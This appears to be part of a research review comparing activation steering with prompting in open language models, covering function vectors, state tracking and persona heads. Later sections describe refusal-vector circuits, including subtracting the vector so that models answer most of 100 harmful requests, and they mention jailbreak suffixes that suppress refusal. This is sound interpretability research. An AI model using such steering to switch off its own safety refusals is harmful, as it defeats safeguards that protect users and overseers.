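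Shih and colleagues built each function vector from 45 prompts and used 32 others to find a layer and a coefficient at which it steered well. They settled on layer 7 of 28 and a coefficient of 15 in Qwen, and on layer 8 of 32 and a coefficient of 10 in Llama. They then ran 64 new prompts per model. Each test started from the shuffled prompt and changed only the hidden state of its last token, in one of five ways:

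1. Repeated transplant: replace the hidden state with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and at every later layer.
2. One-layer transplant: replace it at the chosen layer only, and let the remaining layers run normally.
3. Full-size steering: add the function vector at the chosen layer with its usual coefficient.
4. Natural-size steering: add the function vector after shrinking it to the distance between the correct and the shuffled hidden state.
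5. Equal-size controls: add some other vector, stretched to the length of the full-size function vector.

To score an intervention, they compared the right answer with one wrong answer from the same task, such as a different Spanish word:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

score = average increase in the margin / average increase from the repeated transplant

A score of 0 means no improvement over the shuffled prompt, and a score of 1 means as much improvement as the repeated transplant. The repeated transplant raised the margin by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, which multiplies the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 82 and 14. This result is mainly useful as a yardstick, because the transplant also replaces the hidden state after the last layer, from which the model directly computes the first token of its answer.

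| Change to the last token's hidden state | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated transplant | 1 | 1 |
| One-layer transplant | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The prompt's own shift, stretched | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average shift over other prompts, stretched | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
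| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The one-layer transplant and the natural-size vector each produced less than 2% of the repeated transplant's effect. The full-size vector produced more than half of that effect in both models.

### Measuring the excess

The full-size function vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama. The median distance between the correct and shuffled hidden states was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, so the ratios are

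210.80 / 2.74 ≈ 77 and 20.22 / 0.78 ≈ 26

The scores at natural size are roughly what one would expect if a vector's effect were proportional to its length. In Qwen, 0.544 / 77 is about 0.007, which matches the measured score. In Llama, 0.824 / 26 is about 0.032, which is higher than the measured 0.017 but within its 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.035. The vector therefore has no obvious threshold below which it stops working. The correct demonstrations change the last token only slightly at this layer, and changes that small have little effect there.

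The ratios of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama also depend on using a shuffled prompt as the baseline. With a prompt that has no demonstrations as the baseline, the natural change would probably be larger and the ratios lower. The steering can also be compared with the average output of the few attention heads that the function vector copies. Shih and colleagues multiplied that output by 15 in Qwen and by 10 in Llama, so the steering was 15 and 10 times as strong as those heads' normal contribution.

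The lengths can't be compared between the two models, because adding a vector of a given length can disturb one model a lot and another negligibly. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) gives this reason for scaling each vector by how much the model's own hidden states vary along it.

Function vectors don't always need large coefficients. Todd and colleagues added theirs unscaled, about a third of the way through GPT-J, and accuracy on shuffled prompts rose from 39.1% to 90.8%. They built their vectors from ten heads, while Shih and colleagues used three in Qwen and one in Llama, so Shih and colleagues' large coefficients may partly make up for using fewer heads.

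The location of those heads is a more serious problem. They are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but Shih and colleagues made their changes at layers 7 and 8. The correct prompt's hidden state at layer 7 can't contain the output of a head in layer 16, because that head hasn't run yet. Function vectors could therefore still imitate demonstrations despite the failed transplant, by supplying early what the demonstrations would have supplied several layers later.

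### Other directions of the same length

The equal-size controls show that the function vector's effect in Llama depends on its direction. They were needed because a vector 77 times longer than the natural change might alter the answer whatever its direction. None of the four other directions came close to the function vector's 0.824. Even the prompt's own shift, stretched to 26 times its natural length, left the answer no better (−0.101, with an interval that includes zero). At this layer, Llama's function vector isn't just a longer version of the shift that correct demonstrations produce.

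In Qwen, the prompt's own shift worked about as well as the function vector when both had the same length. This is only weak evidence for a shared past-tense direction, because another task's function vector also worked, with a score of 0.665. These directions may all make the model rely less on the wrong pairs in the prompt, or more on what it already knows about the words. The random direction had a weaker but still positive effect.

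Shih and colleagues warn against reading this as a general difference between Qwen and Llama. The two experiments also differed in task, layer and vector length, and the researchers had picked both settings because steering worked well there.

They also ran a different kind of control, in which the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels. When they swapped the labels, the unsteered models mostly followed the new assignment (93.3% of pairs in Qwen and 70.3% in Llama). But part of the steering effect stayed with the same label regardless of which answer it stood for, so the vectors don't act as a general signal to give the correct answer.

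### Subtracting the vector again

The next few layers could turn a large, unnatural push into the model's usual representation of the task. To check, Shih and colleagues added a function vector at its usual layer, let some layers run, and then subtracted the same vector. The subtraction removes the vector from the residual stream but keeps whatever the layers in between added in response to it. If those layers had already built a lasting representation of the task, the model should still perform the task after the subtraction.

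The experiment used fourteen vectors, seven per model, drawn from four word tasks. Subtracting the vector early removed the task-specific effect every time. Much of the effect survived only if the vector was left in until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama, and by then vectors unrelated to the task also had a lasting effect on the answer. The results showed no sign that the model quickly converts the vector into something self-sustaining.

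The heads' position suggests that the added vector may travel along the residual stream largely unused until it reaches the layers that normally read the heads' outputs. In the two main settings, these layers come after layer 18 in Qwen and after layer 13 in Llama, which fits the depths where subtraction stopped working. If this is right, the vector and the demonstrations could feed the same late layers, even though the hidden states they produce at layers 7 and 8 look nothing alike. This remains a guess, because the experiment doesn't identify which components use the vector.

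### A natural-size edit that the next step used

Changing one token's hidden state at one layer can redirect a model's computation. In the state-tracking experiment, Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a walk among eight states. Each state combines one of four positions with a bit. The position depends only on which moves were made, but the bit also depends on their order, so the model has to track the bit. The model wrote the state after every move.

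At layer 12, on the token that showed the current bit, one experiment added the difference between the average hidden states for the bit's two values, keeping only the part in the register, the 16 directions where the model stores the bit. The edit was therefore as large as the average difference between the two values in those directions. Although the text still showed the old bit, the model computed its next bit from the edited value 80% of the time under one update rule and 91% under another. Edits in 16 random directions succeeded about 2% of the time.

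Two controls make it unlikely that the edit just pushes the model towards a particular answer. In the first, the experimenters kept the edited state and changed the next move. The answer changed as the rule required, matching the actual move 57 and 68 percentage points more often than the alternative move. In the second, they copied in a hidden state from a different walk, in which the same state had led to the opposite next bit. Under the first rule, the model followed the current move on 80% of items and reproduced the other walk's next bit on 20%. A second model, Mistral-7B, followed the edited value even more often, 93% and 94% of the time.

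The register exists because of the training. The original model, and one trained to give only the final state, performed no better than chance on the same test. A model prompted with translation demonstrations has had no such training, and no one knows of a single token that holds the task the way this token holds the bit. The experiment shows what a successful transplant looks like but gives no reason to expect one at layer 8 of an ordinary model.

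The function vector that also steered this model successfully had a median cosine of only 0.254 with the register edit, and just 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay inside the register's 16 directions. But it was also 2.19 times as long. Its movement along the register edit was therefore about

2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

times as long as the register edit itself. The edit moves the hidden state from the average for one value of the bit to the average for the other, so a movement of 0.56 would take it just past the midpoint. The function vector could have worked by flipping the register after all, with the rest of its length doing little. Removing the register component from the vector and steering with what remains would settle this.

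### Layers at which one transplant is enough

Other researchers have changed a model's answers by copying a single hidden state from one prompt into another, including on the same two tasks. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave a model demonstrations followed by a dummy word, then copied the last token's hidden state into a prompt that contained only a new word. In LLaMA 7B, this raised accuracy on English-Spanish translation from 7% to 78%, compared with 76% with demonstrations in the prompt. On the past tense, it raised accuracy from 2% to 74%, compared with 92% with demonstrations.

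Hendel and colleagues had chosen the layer that worked best, which was an intermediate one in every model. Their prompts also contained no shuffled demonstrations, whereas Shih and colleagues' prompts did, and later layers could have attended to them. But that difference probably isn't the main reason for the opposite results. In another test, Hendel and colleagues kept past-tense demonstrations in the prompt while transplanting a hidden state for a different task (turning "go" into "going"). The model performed the transplanted task 95% of the time.

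The choice of layer explains more. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that models process demonstrations in two stages. In lower layers, each demonstration picks up information from the ones before it. Middle layers then gather the results at the last token. A quarter of the way through the network, the last token may therefore not have received information about the task yet.

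Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, provide the closest comparison, because one of their models was also Llama-3.1-8B. They took sentences that a model translates well in one language direction but badly in another. They then copied the last prompt token's hidden state from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. When the successful run was a translation into English, this copying could switch the output to English. In Llama, the effect grew over layers 10 to 13, which come after the layer that Shih and colleagues tested, layer 8.

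In Gemma 3 4B, the same switch was much more abrupt. Transplants before layer 15 did almost nothing. The average gain in overlap with the English reference translation then jumped from 8.0 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16. Qian and Scherrer also took the difference between the average hidden states of the successful and failing runs and added it once, at one token, at its natural size (a coefficient of 1). At layer 16, this steering vector produced a gain of 29.4 points, about as much as the transplant.

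This won't hold for every task. English is the easy case, since these models seem to default to it in their middle layers. Every prompt also named the target language just before the token that Qian and Scherrer changed. When one run targeted Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) and the other Swedish, a transplant switched at most 12% of Gemma's outputs. An average also can't replace a transplant when the answer depends on the particular question. On reading-comprehension questions that Gemma got right in one language and wrong in another, the matching hidden state raised accuracy to 71% at layer 17, while the average state left it at 24%, about chance for four options.

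Some evidence suggests that steering can work in early layers without extreme coefficients. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) subtracted the hidden states of prompts without demonstrations from those of prompts with correct demonstrations, and added the average difference with coefficients of about 0.5 to 5. In six models, including Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers were mostly between 2 and 8. Accuracy on the past-tense task was 82% to 98%. But Nadaf's prompts all named the task, with phrases such as "The opposite of", so the vector only had to strengthen an existing instruction. A shuffled prompt has no such instruction, and its wrong pairs push the model toward other answers.

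For some tasks, a function vector of fixed size can also replace part of what demonstrations do. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies prompts that demonstrate an abstract pattern, in which the third item repeats the first. A single vector roughly substituted for one stage of the circuit that processes these demonstrations, as long as the next stage was intact to use it.

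Shih and colleagues' transplant may also have failed because demonstrations act through several layers or tokens at once. The transplant changed only the last token, so every later layer could still attend to the wrong pairs in the context. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) compares patching one layer with patching several in Pythia-1B, a small model, on prompts where the labels in the demonstrations override the meaning of the text to be classified. Patching one layer closed at most 47.8% of the gap between these prompts and control prompts, while patching three layers together closed 98.4%.

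## Whether instructions and demonstrations themselves share a route

An experimenter can get a model to name capital cities either with an instruction, "Map country names to their capitals", or with a list of countries and their capitals. Prompting can be compared with steering as a single method only if both kinds of prompt have the same effect inside the model. If they work through different parts of the model, no single steering vector can match both, and a mismatch with one of them is weak evidence about prompting in general.

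Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this with function vectors in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). Todd and colleagues had extracted these vectors only from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues also extracted them from instructions, using 50 datasets of simple tasks such as giving antonyms, translating words and picking the first item in a list. Their main models were Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, each before and after post-training.

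### Scoring the attention heads

Following Todd and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues averaged each head's output over 100 prompts per task that the model answered correctly, inserted one head's average at a time into an uninformative prompt, and measured the gain:

head score = P(right answer, one head replaced) − P(right answer, nothing replaced)

P is the probability of the answer's first token. If an uninformative prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 2%, and inserting one head's average output raises it to 5%, the head scores 0.03. They averaged the scores over prompts and tasks and built the function vectors from the 20 highest-scoring heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that the heads found this way with demonstrations matter more for learning from a few examples than induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of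 the current token.

Shuffling the answers makes demonstrations uninformative, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues needed text that resembled an instruction without describing the task. They used gibberish-like strings of tokens sampled from the model, fragments of Wikipedia articles ("The adult cattle egret"), and instructions for other tasks ("Change to past state"). They matched each text to the real instruction in length and in the probability the model assigned to it. Mostly the same heads scored highest with all three kinds of text, so the researchers averaged over them.

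When Davidson and colleagues ran prompts with no instruction and added the resulting instruction vectors a third of the way through the layers, average accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Given the instructions themselves, the two post-trained Llama models reached 83% to 85%.

### How many heads the two kinds of prompt share

Instructions and demonstrations shared 7 of their top 20 heads in both versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 of 20 in both versions of the 8-billion one. Two random sets of 20 would share, on average, about 0.6 heads in the smaller model, which has 672, and 0.4 in the larger one, which has 1,024. The overlap is more than ten times what chance would give, but most of the top heads differ.

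The shared heads tended to be in later layers. Davidson and colleagues found that these heads' outputs under the two kinds of prompt became more similar with depth, possibly because later heads carry information about what kind of answer to give, such as a Spanish word, which is the same however the prompt specifies the task.

Post-training didn't change the number of shared heads, but it shifted the heads that only instructions use from several layers deeper than the demonstration heads to about the same depth. In the OLMo 2 models, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, demonstration vectors worked at every stage, while instruction vectors improved with fine-tuning on example responses and again with training on preferences. Some base models could use an instruction vector from their post-trained version almost as well as that version could. These base models evidently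 had the components that act on the vector but were worse at producing one from an instruction.

The low overlap is partly due to how the heads are scored. A head has to counteract wrong examples to score well on shuffled demonstrations, but only has to supply a missing task to score well on a Wikipedia fragment. The two lists might therefore differ even if the model handled correct demonstrations and instructions in the same way.

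Lists of heads can also differ when the task and the prompts stay the same. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1. They trained these numbers to keep a model's performance high while switching off as many heads as possible, and repeated this ten times on syntax questions in four Llama models. Between 68% and 73% of heads helped in at least one run, but at most 1.5% helped in all ten. So a model has many small sets of heads, each of which is enough for the task.

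Nam and colleagues used a version of the method that contrasts following instructions with learning from demonstrations, and could suppress either ability without disrupting the other. This is better evidence for separate routes than two lists of top heads, because it tests what the model can do without particular heads. The two abilities may still share heads in normal use, because if several sets of heads are each enough for a task, the model may routinely use a head it doesn't need.

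### Combining and swapping the vectors

If the instruction vector and the demonstration vector carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either alone. It did in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer seems to have been a poor one.

However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well as adding the two different ones, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector. This comparison doesn't fully control for size, because two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a sum of length √2 (about 1.41), while a doubled vector has length 2. Scaling the sum back to length 1 would separate the effect of new information from the effect of size.

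*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (2024) comes closer to this, because it averages an instruction vector and a demonstration vector instead of adding them, and an average can't be longer than the longer of the two. In a model that takes both text and images, the averaged vector needed fewer demonstrations to work well, and its performance varied less. Noise reduction could still explain this, since a vector from a handful of demonstrations is a rough estimate, and averaging it with a second estimate may make it less noisy without adding a different kind of information.

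Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by selecting heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and averaging those heads' outputs over the other kind. Both mixtures lowered accuracy, but instruction heads with demonstration outputs usually lowered it less than the reverse. They infer that following an instruction uses heads that also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

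They support this with head scores. The table gives the average scores in the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points of probability.

| Heads selected with | Score on demonstrations | Score on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

In absolute terms, the instruction heads score higher on demonstrations (0.37) than the demonstration heads do on instructions (0.19), but the best scores on demonstrations are also much higher. As a share of the score from the heads selected for each purpose, the instruction heads reach 25% (0.37/1.47) and the demonstration heads 28% (0.19/0.67). In the other three models, the demonstration heads have the larger share, at 33% to 50% compared with 16% to 23% for the instruction heads. The scores are therefore poor support for the claim that one set of heads is more broadly useful, though the difference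 in accuracy remains. They do show that each set has some of the other's effect, which fits two partly overlapping routes.

### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much larger overlap by looking for different heads in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*. They converted each head's output into the vocabulary tokens it corresponds to most strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output corresponds to words like "cities" and "towns" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries with their capitals. They call such heads lexical task heads. Instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. Few were among the top 20 function-vector heads.

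The criterion is generous, because a head qualifies if, for at least 10% of the prompts, one of its ten strongest tokens is on a list of words describing the task. The criterion also requires the same kind of output under both types of prompt, so it favours heads that behave alike in both.

The causal test is more convincing. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over instructions or over demonstrations, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, naming the currency, did not. Because the receiving prompt stayed the same, this test avoids the problem with Davidson and colleagues' two baselines. These heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so the shared route could account for most of a prompt's effect on some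 tasks and a small part on others.

Two prompts may also activate the same heads to different degrees. The lexical task heads produced weaker outputs for prompts that led to wrong answers than for successful prompts, and replacing the weak outputs with stronger ones corrected some of the failures.

### Format changes the vector too

Function vectors can differ a great deal even when they all come from demonstrations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven concepts, such as "antonym" and "cause and effect", from open-ended examples in English and in another language, and from multiple-choice questions. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles.

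Their steering test suggests why. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed English antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". An antonym vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French antonyms raised the probability of the first pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. A function vector therefore encodes how to write the answer as well as the relation between question and answer.

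Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs depended on the concept and not on the format. Vectors from these heads pushed the model towards "sweet" whichever format they came from, but they generally steered less strongly and had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. So the heads that represent the concept most consistently are different from the heads that do most to make the model apply it.

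### Task information that only some tokens carry

Davidson and colleagues recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested how much the choice of token matters. Their prompts listed demonstrations, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer. In Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, they copied the hidden state of one token, at one layer, into the corresponding token of a prompt without demonstrations, and checked whether the model then performed the task.

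Activations from the colon just before the answer made another run perform the task well for 12 of 14 simple tasks. For most tasks, activations from the other formatting tokens, such as "Q", its colon and "A", restored almost no performance. A linear classifier could still identify the task from nearly any of these tokens. So the model carries information about the task throughout the prompt, but in a form that transfers to another run mainly just before the answer.

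The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as finding how many words in a list are colours. The models improved at these with more demonstrations, but the copied state recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model doesn't condense into one hidden state.

A vector from the last token can also miss the later parts of an answer. When the demonstrations called for a different operation on each of several words, the state at the colon carried only the first operation. Usable information about the later operations formed at the commas before each answer, and even copying the states at the commas didn't fully restore those operations. If a last-token vector is added only once, the model might therefore start correctly and then stop doing the task, where the full prompt would have succeeded. The failure would reflect where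 the vector came from and where it was added. Li and colleagues recommend intervening again at the boundaries between subtasks.

Instructions seem to leave usable information earlier in the prompt. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took the hidden state at an instruction's final punctuation mark, before the model had read the question. They copied it into a filler token that preceded the question in a prompt without the instruction. In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, this raised the right answer in the model's ranking of next tokens. A vector from the prompt's last token captures only as much of this information as has reached that token.

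Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that copying two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Methods that test one component at a time can therefore underestimate a component's effect. If two heads each raise the probability of the right answer by 1 percentage point alone but by 10 points together, Davidson and colleagues' score would give each of them 0.01. Such combinations may partly explain why Davidson and colleagues' top 20 demonstration heads scored, on average, 2.2 to 4.8 times as high as their top 20 instruction heads. Li and colleagues copied one layer at a time, so they could have missed task information spread across several layers at other tokens.

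### Matching the vector to the prompt

A steering vector made from demonstrations can have a low cosine similarity with the shift an instruction causes because demonstrations and instructions themselves cause different shifts. The low similarity then reflects a difference between two ways of prompting, not between steering and prompting. For example, Braun and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at most 0.44 between vectors from instructions and vectors from demonstrations, even at the same token.

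A fair comparison of steering and prompting should therefore take the steering vector and the hidden-state shift from the same kind of prompt, in the same format and at the same token. Shih and colleagues' natural-size tests largely did this, since their function vectors and transplanted states both came from demonstrations. So the difference between instructions and demonstrations can't explain why those transplants failed.

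Ha and colleagues' comparison of empathy vectors with persona prompts doesn't meet this requirement. The shift caused by a plain instruction to be empathetic would be a useful baseline, because it might overlap with the persona shifts as little as the empathy vectors do.

### What function vectors leave out

A function vector leaves out the MLPs' contributions, information at other token positions, and any variation in a head's output from one question to the next. Davidson and colleagues therefore say their results can't rule out a common task representation that their method doesn't detect.

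For some tasks the omitted part is large. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) used ten demonstrations to teach GPT-J and Qwen3-4B to find the negating word in a sentence ("not" in "I do not call customer service often") and to identify the words it applies to ("call customer service often"). They then tested function vectors and the last token's whole hidden state on sentences that each model had answered correctly with the demonstrations. Accuracy reached 80% to 90% on finding the negating word but only 0% to 50% on identifying the words it applies to.

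High accuracy wouldn't prove that a vector reproduces the prompt's effect either, because two runs can both rank "Cairo" first while one gives it a probability of 90% and the other 30%. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that earlier work judged these vectors by accuracy alone. It proposes comparing the probabilities a vector produces for all possible next tokens with those that real demonstrations produce.

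## Whether the two methods converge on the same later features and circuits

A system prompt and a steering vector can change a model's hidden states in different directions and still trigger the same computation a few layers later. The evidence for this is mixed. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the effect of constant steering looked more like a prompt's in later layers, and Danilov and colleagues found that later layers turned some added features into movement along an axis taken from prompts. But Shih and colleagues found no sign that later layers quickly turn a function vector into something lasting. All three studies compared hidden states or outputs. To find out whether the two methods use the same circuits, researchers have to identify the attention heads, MLPs and features involved.

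### What would show a shared mechanism

Suppose a system prompt and a steering vector each make a model refuse to give a cake recipe. If they work by the same mechanism, the same later components should contribute to both refusals, and disabling those components should stop both methods from working. The model should also still refuse if an experimenter replaces the components' outputs in the steered run with their outputs from the prompted run.

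Each of these results is weak evidence on its own. The same components may matter in both cases because the model needs them for almost any reply, as with the overlapping circuits that Li and Subramani found for different tasks. Disabling a component can stop a refusal by damaging the model as a whole. A swap leaves the refusal intact if the component plays no part in the refusal.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a theory of how parts of a network can correspond to steps in a simpler algorithm, explains why steering can't replace copying part of a hidden state from one input's run to another's. An experimenter might steer with a component that has the same value for every input. Copying it between runs would change nothing, so the model can't be using it to tell inputs apart, but changing it by hand could still alter the output. An experimenter can therefore learn to control a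 model's reasoning by steering without learning how the model reasons.

The components must also come after both the prompt and the point where the vector is added. A prompt may act through an attention head in layer 15, but a vector added after layer 20 can't, except by changing the words of the reply.

The state-tracking model that Shih and colleagues trained would be well suited to testing this. When they edited the stored bit, cutting a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect under one update rule. Under the other rule, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and cutting four connections removed 68.7%. A function vector also steered the model under the first rule, although it changed the hidden state mostly in different directions from the edit. Cutting the layer-22 connection while steering with the function vector would show whether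 the vector's effect also depends on that connection.

### The circuit behind refusal steering

In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced a refusal vector's effect through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They extracted the vector using Arditi and colleagues' method, then added it to cause refusals or subtracted it to prevent them.

To find the circuit, they ran the same reply through the model with and without steering. They then scored every connection from the output of one component to the input of a later one:

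connection score = (sender's output with steering − sender's output without) · (sensitivity of the next-token preference to the receiver's input)

The next-token preference is the logit of the steered model's top token minus the logit of the unsteered model's top token. The sensitivity is the gradient of this preference, averaged over ten steps from no steering to full steering. If steering changes a head's output by 2 in a direction where each unit raises the preference by 0.5, the connection scores 1. The researchers skipped positions where both models had the same top token and averaged the scores over the rest.

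They combined the highest-scoring connections into a circuit and tested it by resetting all other connections to their unsteered values. Between 8% and 11% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the vector's effect on the next-token preference, while those outside the circuit recovered almost none of it.

For Gemma and Llama, they also trained two other refusal vectors at the same layer. One made the desired replies more probable, and the other made the model prefer them to the opposite replies. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but any two of their circuits shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also recovered most of another vector's effect, whereas random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%.

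This is the best evidence that changes in quite different directions can lead to the same later computation. Two random circuits that each contained 10% of the connections would share only about 10% of their connections. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal. A harder comparison would use a vector for another behaviour, such as politeness, because any vector added at that layer might affect the output through many of the same connections.

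They could also set 85% to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. In Llama, the difference-in-means vector lost about 5% of its success on one set of harmful requests when they kept only 9 of its 3,072 numbers. The remaining numbers were in the same positions across the three vectors more often than chance would predict. The low cosines may therefore come largely from parts of the vectors that have little effect on refusal.

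### Attention weights and values

Almost none of the most important connections in the refusal circuits led to queries or keys, which set the attention weights. Most led to values, to MLPs or directly to the output.

Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by freezing parts of the computation. At each step of a steered reply, they ran the model without steering on the text so far, saved the attention weights and imposed them on the steered run. They did the same with the values. In two other tests, they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs to the values or the MLPs. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the models answered with the refusal vector subtracted.

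| Further change | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 85 | 83 |
| Attention weights frozen | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| Values frozen | 6 | 25 | 33 |
| Vector removed from the values' inputs | 20 | 47 | 37 |
| Vector removed from the MLPs' inputs | 57 | 9 | 50 |

Freezing the attention weights reduced performance by 8.83% and freezing the values reduced it by 64%, averaged over this test and the one in which steering made the models refuse harmless requests.

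Part of this result probably follows from adding the same vector at every token. Let c be the change that the vector makes to each key. The score for token j is then

q · (kⱼ + c) = q · kⱼ + q · c

If steering changes every key by the same vector c, every score for a query q changes by q · c, so the attention weights stay the same. If it also changes every value by d, the head's weighted average changes by d wherever it attends, because the weights add up to one. This is only approximate in real models, which also normalise hidden states and encode each token's position, and steering can still change the weights through the query. Still, attention weights may play a small role mainly because steering adds the same vector at every token, rather than because of how refusal works.

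The cancellation doesn't occur when an experimenter steers only one token, and Zhu and Zhu's replacement for a prompt token relies on changing that token's attention weight. The vectors they built this way were highly correlated with ordinary difference-in-means vectors, so nearly the same direction may work through attention weights in one setting and mainly through values in another.

A prompt, by contrast, depends on attention weights. Freezing these weights at their values from a run without the instruction would leave the instruction's tokens with no attention, so they could not affect the reply. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied also worked at least partly by drawing attention away from the harmful request. Prompting and constant steering therefore act on the computation in different ways, but their effects could still converge in later layers.

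To see what each head passes on because of the vector, Cheng and colleagues also converted d into the vocabulary tokens it corresponds to most strongly. For one head in Gemma, all three refusal vectors gave words like "forbidding", even though one of the vectors gave meaningless tokens when converted directly. For a head in a later layer, two of the vectors gave words about harm but the third didn't, so the three don't converge completely.

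Vectors for other behaviours may act through different circuits. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that when its reasoning vectors were added near the end of Qwen, the part of the gain that depended on attention came through the values of a single head. In Llama, no single head accounted for that part.

None of these experiments on refusal includes prompting. Cheng and colleagues compared steered runs with unsteered ones and did not trace refusal caused by a system prompt. Their harmful requests did make the unsteered models refuse, but the connection scores measure what steering changes, not how the request leads to a refusal. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes jailbreak prompts as suppressing the same circuit that refusal steering uses. It cites papers on attacks as support, but an attack's success doesn't show which circuit it suppressed.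 Researchers could use the existing scoring method to compare prompted runs with unprompted ones.

### Heads that produce a prompted persona

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used system prompts that asked for or discouraged six traits, including evil, humour and sycophancy, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted persona vectors from the residual stream and from the separate outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP.

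The persona vector's direction in the residual stream changed abruptly at one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama) and stayed nearly constant up to the last layer. To find which heads caused this change, each head was scored by the dot product of its contribution with the whole attention layer's persona vector. The same three heads in that layer scored highest for all six traits.

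They then kept the persona prompt in place and set the outputs of high-scoring heads in Qwen to zero, one layer after another. Trait scores fell sharply as they disabled the heads in layers 20, 15 and 19, but disabling random heads had no such effect. Coherence and general knowledge held up. Instruction-following also didn't decline when they disabled the heads in layers 20 and 15, which matters because a model that had stopped following instructions would ignore a persona prompt too. The prompt's effect seems to depend on these heads, though evidently on more than the three in layer 20.

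Izawa and colleagues then compared steering the three heads with steering the residual stream after the same layer's MLP. They measured the average trait score that each method could reach while the replies stayed coherent. For humour in Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7 and steering the residual stream reached 17.8. They compared five places to steer, both for adding a trait under a neutral prompt and for suppressing one under a persona prompt. The three heads did best in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The exceptions in Llama came from amplifying harmful traits, where steering the residual stream just after the attention heads worked better.

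The same heads thus help to produce a prompted persona and are a good place to add one by steering. But ordinary residual-stream steering adds its vector after these heads have run, so disabling them should stop the prompt from producing the persona while leaving the effect of steering largely unchanged. The vector may supply what the heads would have written to the residual stream, in which case the two methods would converge just after the heads' layer.

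Izawa and colleagues didn't test this directly. A direct test would be to disable the heads under a persona prompt and restore their average prompted output at its natural size. When they steered one head at a time, they added 7.5 times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. An effect at that strength doesn't show that the natural difference is enough.

In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, such heads were spread over several layers, so convergence at a single point may be specific to smaller models. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also locates heads with prompts, by comparing runs with and without a prefix that asks for a particular emotion. It proposes the same method for languages and characters, with prefixes such as "Answer as a pirate".

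### Breaking a steering vector into features

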